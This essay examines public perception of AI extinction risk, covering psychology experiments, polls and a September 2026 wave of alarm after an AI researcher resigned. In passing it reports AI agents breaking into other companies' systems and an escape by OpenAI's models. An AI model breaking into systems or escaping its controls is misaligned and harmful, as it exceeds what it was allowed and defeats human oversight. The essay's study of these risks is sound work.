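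Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) conclude in *The Worst-First Heuristic* that people concentrate too much on the biggest obstacle, whereas Elga and colleagues found that people gave too little to the biggest threats. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants could win only if two independent events both happened, one with a 20% chance and the other with a 40% chance. Raising the 20% to 35% would give them a 14% chance of winning, as would raising the 40% to 70%. People preferred to improve the less likely event, even when the alternative was to raise the 40% to 74%, which is slightly better. The tasks may explain the difference between the two findings, because people dividing a budget among three headings tend to put something under each. Neither study's participants multiplied well, but we can't tell from this whether the public would neglect the greatest danger to humanity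 or become fixated on it.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes a game with smaller risks. In each of 100 rounds, players had a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which meant losing all the bonus money they had earned and being unable to earn more. They could pay to halve the risk for that round. They paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the larger ones, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. The multiplication rule also applies to repeated risks, so a 2.5% risk per round leaves only an 8% chance of surviving all 100. These risks are closer to the ones people discuss for AI, although losing a bonus is far less serious than human extinction.

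In all these tasks the experimenters supplied the probabilities, so someone could divide the money perfectly and still be badly wrong about how dangerous AI is.

### Fairly likely, but not the top priority

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they thought extinction was from any cause, not only AI. The median answer for roughly the next hundred years was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. In a recent survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk, the median was 6% for this century. So if the typical American in these surveys ignores extinction, it is not because it seems impossible.

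But another group of Americans, whose median estimate was also 5%, ranked reducing extinction risk sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. Their answers varied more on extinction than on any other issue. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be before it should be society's very highest priority, the median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

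They tried to change these views in two ways. One was to have some participants compare extinction with a smaller disaster, which might help if scope neglect was the problem. They first asked these participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. This group set a much lower threshold for extinction than the others, with a median of 9.5% instead of 20%, but was no more willing to put extinction ahead of everyday issues.

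The other attempt was a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. The lesson didn't change people's priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, which the researchers hadn't expected. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, or that participants didn't know how to apply the lesson to extinction.

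### A mistake or a different set of values?

People who think the step from 80% to 100% is the smaller one may have a good reason, and survey answers can't settle whether they do. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, but some philosophers argue that this doesn't make causing it any more wrong, because people who never exist have no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that possible future people can have claims on us. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and worth preserving whether or not adding more happy lives is good.

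Some people also doubt that the future will be good. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) discusses thinkers who believe that human lives contain too much suffering to be worth starting, or that humans treat animals so badly that the world might be better without us. The American participants in Schubert and colleagues' preliminary survey expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse. Pessimists who aren't especially troubled by the loss of the future aren't overlooking it, though they may be wrong about what it will be like.

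The effect of the reminder suggests that some people overlook the long-term future. Half of the British participants who read the reminder found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 23% of those who didn't. If the reminder worked by making people think of the future, about a quarter of those who answered the original question would have changed their answer after a moment's thought. The other half of those who read the reminder still thought the step to 80% was worse, and forgetfulness can't explain their answer because they had just read about the long term.

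The low priority that people give to extinction is harder to defend. A 5% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, even if future generations don't count. Many people's answers are also inconsistent, whatever their values. In Coleman and colleagues' first American survey, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, but 71% of the same participants said extinction would have to be more likely than they thought it was to deserve that priority. At least a third of them must have given both answers.

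A person with consistent views could still rank healthcare first. In the same survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues didn't ask how much a given sum of money would achieve. Governments know how to build hospitals, so someone who takes extinction seriously but thinks nobody yet knows how to make it less likely has a reason to fund hospitals instead. Changing that person's mind would require showing that a particular measure would work.

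## September 2026: an old warning suddenly gets attention

Most participants in these experiments had probably never been asked about human extinction before, but in September 2026 people across the United States were discussing it at dinner and in Bible study groups. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. His most widely shared line, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, was that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

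Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The warnings were about future AI. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger called the risk from them low.

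Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called Coxon's words "scary as hell", though Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* also quotes him saying that a pause was impossible because China would not pause. The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026) describes the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders appearing at a conference with Steve Bannon, a longtime ally of President Trump. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and soon called such fears a hoax, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

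The Wall Street Journal reported alarm among people with no connection to the AI industry, in a story that Hindustan Times republished as *America's great AI freakout has begun*. Two parents approached a New Jersey congressman at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on. Views of the Wikipedia article on extinction risk from AI rose more than tenfold.

### Why this warning and not the others

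Several better-known people had given the same warning in earlier years. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reviews the recent warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a post about neglected safety that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about a million views in two days. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of slowing development. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

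One explanation is salience. A named man had just given up his job, a senior colleague had given a number, and the date was close enough that most readers could expect to live to see it. Recent reports of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems also gave people something to picture. These details make a danger easier to notice and recall, which could make it seem more likely (the availability heuristic) without strengthening the argument for it.

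The earlier warnings are a rough test of this explanation, and they support it only in part. Hinton was far more famous than Coxon and gave a number at least as high. Leike and Sharma were insiders who quit. A famous name, a number and a resignation therefore can't be enough to explain the attention. The near date and the agents are better candidates, although the July letter also followed an escape by OpenAI's models. With so few cases that differ in so many ways, it is easy to pick the decisive feature afterwards, which is the hindsight bias Yudkowsky warned about.

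Lichtenberg suggests that the audience had changed more than the message. Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI, became the majority view between February and March 2026. By September, 77% of Americans in one poll worried that electricity rates would rise. As the affect heuristic predicts, people who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe that its products could kill them.

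Chance may have mattered too. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so more of them repeat it. In a related process, an information cascade, people have a sensible reason to copy each other. Suppose everyone has a private hunch about AI that is right two times out of three, and people state their views in turn. If the first two are alarmed, the third should also say she is alarmed, even if her own hunch is that there is no cause for alarm, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth learns nothing from her statement, since she would have made it either way, so he joins in for the same reason. Everyone after him can do the same, so a very large crowd can end up agreeing on the basis of the first two hunches.

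A cascade may start for a trivial reason, such as which accounts happened to share a post first. But cascades can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

### Did people simply learn something?

The rival explanation is that people reasonably changed their views in response to new evidence. Specialists had heard the warning many times, but it was new to most of the public. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, told the Journal that the message "never broke containment until now". A parent at a hockey game who hears that a research leader at a top AI company puts the risk above 10% has learned something relevant, even if she could have read something similar in 2023.

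Some of the evidence was also new to specialists. The agents' misbehaviour was evidence about the machines themselves, not just about people's opinions of them. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could lead to AI systems that improve themselves. Axios argued that it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, because they see models the public hasn't seen. It was also hard to dismiss Coxon as promoting his employer's shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have owned any, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

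How far such news should move someone depends on how much more likely the news would be if the danger were high than if it were low. Suppose a woman starts with a p(doom) of 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and thinks the September news is twice as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one. Her odds become 2 to 19, and her p(doom) rises to about 9.5%. To go from 5% to 90%, she would need news about 170 times as likely in the dangerous world.

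A single resignation is probably weak evidence by this standard. AI companies employ thousands of people, some of whom believed in the danger before the technology worked, so one of them might well resign in alarm even if the danger were small. Zack Korman founded an AI security company and watched this movement develop at Oxford. In Broad and Metz's New York Times article, *AI could possibly end humanity*, he says that too many of its thinkers interpret every event through a story they have told for more than a decade. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's number for a similar reason. Most people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting an extinction caused by AI.

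Either salience or learning could have produced the alarm in September. If people mainly responded to salience, their worry should fade as the coverage does. If they learned something, their worry should last until they learn something else, and people who had already been following AI closely should have changed their minds less in September than people who had not.

### Feeling that lags behind argument

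The news seems to have shaken some people by making vivid a claim they already knew. An ex-girlfriend of Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, wrote to him that week, "It's exactly what you've been saying for years."

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this gap in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had already written a long report on why advanced AI might take power from humans, and he had expected AI to improve, but the language models of 2022 and 2023 still made the danger feel more real to him. Carlsmith distinguishes between the conclusions a person reaches through argument and the person's gut beliefs. Gut beliefs respond to what people can see, so people may not feel alarmed about a future technology until it arrives.

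He thinks this is a mistake people can correct in advance, because a rule of probability limits how someone may expect to change their mind. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the person might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks there is an even chance that new evidence will lower it to 4%, the other possibility must be a rise to 16%. A small rise can be the likely outcome if a large fall is also possible. For example, a 90% chance of moving to 11% and a 10% chance of falling to 1% still average 10%. But someone who is at 10% now and sure they will be at 30% once they see really powerful AI is being inconsistent, and should be at 30% already.

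By 2026 it was easy to predict that another researcher would quit an AI company and say that the work might kill everyone. A reader who knew about Hinton, Leike and Sharma, and who tripled her p(doom) when Coxon did the same, made an error somewhere. Under Carlsmith's rule, her August and September estimates are inconsistent given what she could have foreseen, but the rule doesn't show whether she was too calm in August or too frightened in September.

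### Dread and unfamiliarity

Long before this episode, psychologists had studied why some dangers frighten people more than others. The best-known work is by Paul Slovic, who summarized it in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on characteristics such as how new they are and how much control people have over them. The ratings clustered into two dimensions. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second, unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their harm.

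These qualities predicted the public's fears better than the number of deaths did. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed estimates of yearly deaths much more closely.

AI scores high on both dimensions. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that AI is "obviously not understood and not under our perceived control", and that this causes great social concern. He compared AI to flying, which people fear more than driving although flying is safer. A Financial Times column that El Cronista published in Spanish lists similar "fear factors" from a review by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, and gives AI the highest ratings.

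The comparison with flying, like the flood insurance studies, relies on a count of past losses, which we don't have for extinction by AI. Some qualities that raise dread, such as lack of control, are also reasons to worry. Slovic didn't treat the public's fears as mere error. He pointed out that a small accident in an unfamiliar system can alarm people far more than a train crash that kills many, because they take it as a sign that worse accidents will follow. The misbehaving agents of 2026 did much less damage than a train crash, but they may have been a sign of worse to come.

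The same psychology can also explain why people are not frightened enough. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next 50 years. Most people would surely hold off on using it. Wiggins thinks people are less wary of AI because they associate nuclear power with bombs and meltdowns, but see AI as a tool that helps with everyday tasks.

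Within the same month, Hammitt explained why people fear AI so much and Wiggins explained why they fear it so little. The Financial Times column shows how the same kind of bias could distort estimates of the risk in either direction. Loud talk about p(doom) makes disaster easy to imagine, which could push estimates too high, but rogue agents have not hacked the reader's own inbox, which could push them too low. Irritation at the hum of a nearby data centre could inflate someone's fear, while irritation at people who care more about future lives than present ones could lead someone to dismiss a sound warning.

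A theory that fits both results needs a prediction that could fail. If unfamiliarity makes AI frightening, people who use it should be less afraid than people who don't. Wiggins's account seems to predict the same, since users have the most pleasant associations with AI. In 2023 YouGov found the opposite. Among Americans who never used AI tools, 37% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 in which 36% of all respondents were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Frequent users may differ in other ways, such as how much they read about technology, so these figures don't show that using AI causes worry. But they are evidence against the idea that the people who fear AI are mainly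 those who have never tried it.

### What the polls show before and after

Concern about extinction was not rising steadily before 2026. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race. When YouGov asked again that November, the figure was 43%, and the 36% that MarketingProfs reported is from a year later. The question is ambiguous, since a person may be "concerned" because extinction seems likely or because it would be terrible.

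The later increase came from liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. New evidence about AI was available to both groups, so these figures don't fit the simple explanation that everyone learned the same facts. The two groups may have heard different parts of the evidence or trusted different people.

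Polls about how likely AI is to cause extinction give very different results. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same survey, Android Central reports, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. But when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, only 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The fear is unlikely to have halved in those months, while opposition to data centres was growing. The wording probably matters more, since some people may think a disaster could "destroy humanity" and still leave survivors.

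The week after Coxon resigned, the firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for POLITICO. As The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Comparing these results with a poll from the previous October can't show how much September changed people's minds, because the comparison depends on whether the moderate answers count. Including them gives 63%, an apparent rise of ten points, while leaving them out gives 37%, an apparent fall. Someone can see a moderate risk of something and still think it unlikely, as a surgeon might when describing a one-in-ten chance of complications.

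Reuters and Ipsos did ask one question before and after. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With 1,277 people in the September sample, a three-point change could easily be chance. Yet 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. The repeated question was about the effect AI was already having on society, so someone newly afraid of extinction had no particular reason to change their answer.

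By the end of the month, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order of worries and very little support for stopping AI altogether.

### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

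In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, against 5 or 6% of everyone else. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether a voter treated AI as a priority, and most of the voters who did prioritize AI had some other reason.

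Extinction also ranked low among fears about AI itself. Anthropic commissioned a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that 64% of respondents worried about job losses. A rogue AI destroying civilization came last, at 27%.

The September polls found more worry about AI and wide support for slowing it down, but a voter who is worried and wants a slowdown can still choose a candidate because of rents or hospitals. AI did matter in the November midterm elections. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was already calling it a central issue on 9 September, a day after Coxon resigned, and gave electricity bills and jobs as the reasons. So even if AI rose in voters' rankings of issues that autumn, the rise wouldn't show that they had begun to vote based on the risk of extinction.

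### Belief without action

SmarterArticles takes the lack of mass protest as a sign that people don't hold the belief as a conviction. Its main example is a march in London, the largest ever held specifically about AI safety, which drew only about 300 people. But the march took place in February, so it can't show how people responded to the events of September. Some people did act that month, though the numbers were small compared with 100 million views. Soares sold more books in one day than he usually did in a week, and several individuals donated to Ladish's nonprofit, including one who gave $40,000.

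Many survey answers probably don't express a settled belief. In the 2023 YouGov survey, 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. People can answer such a question in a few seconds, so a finding that half the public expects AI to destroy humanity doesn't necessarily mean that half the public is seriously worried about it.

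Other people may sincerely hold the belief but see little they can do about it. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone can consistently keep asking a chatbot for recipes, because stopping would not make extinction noticeably less likely. The same goes for a person who worries about the climate and takes a flight. Voting is a better test of sincerity, and the climate example gives some reason to doubt that people mean what they say. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* points out that over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet Europe's green parties saw no huge surge in support.

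Choices that make sense only if a person expects the disaster would be better evidence of belief. A worker who puts a 50% chance on extinction within ten years has much less reason to save for retirement, whether or not anyone can prevent it. Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at property in the countryside. If so, they sincerely expect a disaster, but they could still be wrong.

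Inaction today may also be a poor guide to what people will do later. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022, after the Supreme Court ended it. Voters who now call human extinction from AI likely but rank it below everything else might change their priorities just as fast after a serious accident. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to change them.

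## Does fear of extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

The September warnings annoyed some people who worry about AI for other reasons. Two days after Coxon resigned, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI was already causing harm and that constant talk about the end of the world had made things worse. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a column in the Los Angeles Times, objected that such warnings "distract from the real, present-day harms", such as job losses and the environmental damage from data centres.

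Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the point more mildly in a November interview with Mills (2026), *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He said that we should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but also about a thousand other things that are already going to happen. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them, and he fears nobody will discuss such policies if all the panic is about AI killing everyone.

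The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms dates back to at least 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects versions from that year, including a *Nature* editorial and remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who saw such talk as a diversion by people investing heavily in AI companies.

Calling something a distraction assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. Marcus calls the predictions absurd fantasies. A writer at Talking Points Memo, in *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*, thinks that extinction distracts people from lesser catastrophes, and that whether it is possible is "almost beside the point". But how much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, some neglect of other problems may be justified, but if the chance is one in a billion,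 almost none is. Psychologists can't settle how much attention extinction deserves, but they can test whether fear of it makes people care less about present harms.

### Is worry in limited supply?

This complaint relies on what psychologists call the finite pool of worry, the idea that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. A mother whose child is in hospital may stop worrying about her leaking roof. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues wrote in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023) that nobody had yet produced conclusive evidence for this idea. They also described a finite pool of attention, in which attending to one threat leaves less attention for others, whether or not people's worry about those others changes.

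Sisco and colleagues tested both ideas during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. They tracked how much people in the United States, Italy and China attended to and worried about various threats, and how much those threats were discussed in the news and on Twitter. As attention to COVID and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They found the same pattern in a large sample of Americans they followed over time.

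For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, even though the COVID-19 pandemic had begun in between. Other studies have found that worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts, and the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed.

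Worry might even spread from one danger to another. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes this rival idea, which psychologists call affect generalization. It seems especially plausible for AI because extinction and present harms would have the same source, whereas a pandemic and a warming climate have less in common. Someone who comes to dread AI because it might kill everyone may also become more suspicious of a program that screens job applications, much as the affect heuristic would predict.

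If Sisco and colleagues are right, both sides of the argument about distraction may have a point, because fear of extinction may draw attention away from present harms without making people less worried about them. Someone who spends a week reading about Coxon may read nothing about data centres that week and still be just as worried about their electricity bill.

### What happened when people read about extinction

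Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

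In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated catastrophic outcomes, present harms and benefits. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause each outcome or be able to. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

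The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average ratings. A plus sign means a higher rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
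| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

In both experiments, the headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a second, ten-point version of the question in June, the rise was too uncertain to count as clear evidence. Concern about present harms mostly rose slightly too, as it would if worry about one risk spreads to others, but only the February increase was statistically clear.

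The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they applied a stricter standard, which this result narrowly missed. The larger experiment in June found a small rise instead. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments are therefore consistent with a slight distraction, but not with the large one that critics describe.

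Participants also remained more worried about present harms. In June, participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and thought present harms more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although a catastrophe that threatens humanity should be far worse than biased software. Scope neglect could explain this, or the scale may have been too short for people who gave present harms a high rating to rate catastrophe much higher.

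The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes announced this result by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against people who fear extinction.

The experiments have limits. Participants saw a handful of headlines once and answered soon afterwards, whereas a newspaper reader may see such headlines daily for months. They also rated each danger separately, so they never had to choose between them. Someone can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten and still have only one evening a week to campaign about either. Hoes was cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

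The news in September 2026 exposed Americans to far more than five headlines, and the polls that followed don't suggest that they had forgotten about present harms. Americans were no less likely than in August to think AI was having a negative effect on society, and they still worried more about people misusing AI than about AI threatening human survival. These polls had no control group, so concern about present harms might have risen further without the warnings.

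### Legislatures, newsrooms and investors

The distraction claim could be true of institutions even if it is false of the people in them. A person's worry may have no fixed limit, but a legislature has limited time and a front page has room for only a few stories. When Coxon's warning spread, the House of Representatives had one week left before recessing until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

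Swoboda and colleagues examined this version of the claim by setting it out as a formal argument. One premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

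The other premise is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms if it has these effects. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues examined the premises. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would make people neglect present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found most of the links weak. Executives are prominent in the debate, but executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, and usually played the dangers down. AI companies still have to respond to present harms that embarrass them. In 2024 Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the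 largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as talk of extinction increased, and that organizations working on present harms were still being funded.

They concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction. But they conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published a letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that any step is wrong.

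Their evidence about politicians is out of date. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the most advanced models, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Some of the bills that WLRN listed in September 2026 would require developers of advanced AI to undergo audits or to be able to shut their systems down. Others would set guidelines for controlling AI agents or ban superintelligence. Politicians now clearly do write bills about future AI. But WLRN was reporting on the response to doomsday warnings, so its list would naturally favor such bills, and some of them responded to something that had already happened, the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer.

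Lawmakers were also working on present harms. In April, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), the AI bill most likely to become law was one that would ban AI companions for minors. Another bill would stop companies from training AI on copyrighted work without permission. In 2025, Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes (Homeland Security News Wire, *How Should AI Be Regulated?*).

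Fear of extinction can also help people who want action on present harms. Congressman Ro Khanna responded to the September warnings by demanding that companies face liability or criminal penalties when their AI does something illegal (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*, 2026). Such a rule could apply to fraud today as well as to a rogue superintelligence later.

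The clearest sign of a trade-off is a proposed federal law. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) wanted Congress to address catastrophic risks and consumer harms, and to leave energy use and jobs "for another day". The Los Angeles Times columnist and Mollick accuse others of neglecting those same two problems. But Schonander and MacCarthy left them out because they thought a narrower law could win votes from both parties, and they kept consumer harms in. Their proposal shows that a bill can cover only so many issues, but not that jobs were left out to make room for extinction.

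To show that fear of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, someone would have to know what Congress would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. It might have passed a law on job losses, or it might have ignored AI entirely.

There is even less evidence on newsrooms. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists are credulous towards people from the AI industry and either ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". Mollick told Mills that he was shocked by how rarely workers and managers appear in stories about AI. Both may be right, but neither counts stories from before and after the warnings.

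Such a count would need care, because total coverage of AI can grow. Suppose a newspaper used to run 100 stories a month about AI, 10 of them on extinction, and now runs 300, with 150 on extinction. Other AI topics now get 150 stories instead of 90, although their drop from 90% to 50% of the coverage looks like crowding out. Any news that the extra stories displaced was about something other than AI.

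Marcus's main complaint is that talk of extinction brings AI companies money. He says that every time people scream that AI will kill everyone, investors put in billions more, which makes the companies richer and more powerful. In his March 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he called such talk "essentially free publicity". Surveys of worry can't test this complaint, because such talk could do harm this way even if everyone stayed just as worried about jobs and bias as before.

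Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, around the time that warnings about extinction became prominent. Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT caused both, because it impressed investors and frightened people who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast. To support his account, Marcus would need to show that investors put in more money after warnings than the products alone would have attracted.

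### How experts and voters rate the dangers

If fear of extinction crowded out other concerns, we would expect people to rate it above other risks from AI. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters, conducted in October 2023, a few months after the first big wave of public warnings. It covered 18 AI risks, including lost privacy, discrimination, economic instability, terrorist attacks, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Respondents estimated the chance that each would happen in the next decade or two and rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic.

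Experts and voters ranked the risks in a broadly similar order. Both thought extinction, the collapse of civilisation and an AI dictatorship were much less likely than economic and ethical problems such as unstable job markets and lost privacy, but would have a much larger impact. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments saw no such difference in impact, perhaps because the studies used different scales and asked about different outcomes.

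Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. They were especially worried about misuse, such as terrorists building weapons with AI, and they also thought extinction and similar outcomes more likely than the experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts were complacent or the voters alarmist. The expert sample is also a weak guide to the field, because the team emailed 8,000 researchers and only 118 finished the survey.

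Voters who thought civilisational catastrophes were likely also tended to think a financial meltdown was likely. If people had a finite pool of worry, we would expect the opposite, although some people may give high answers to every question.

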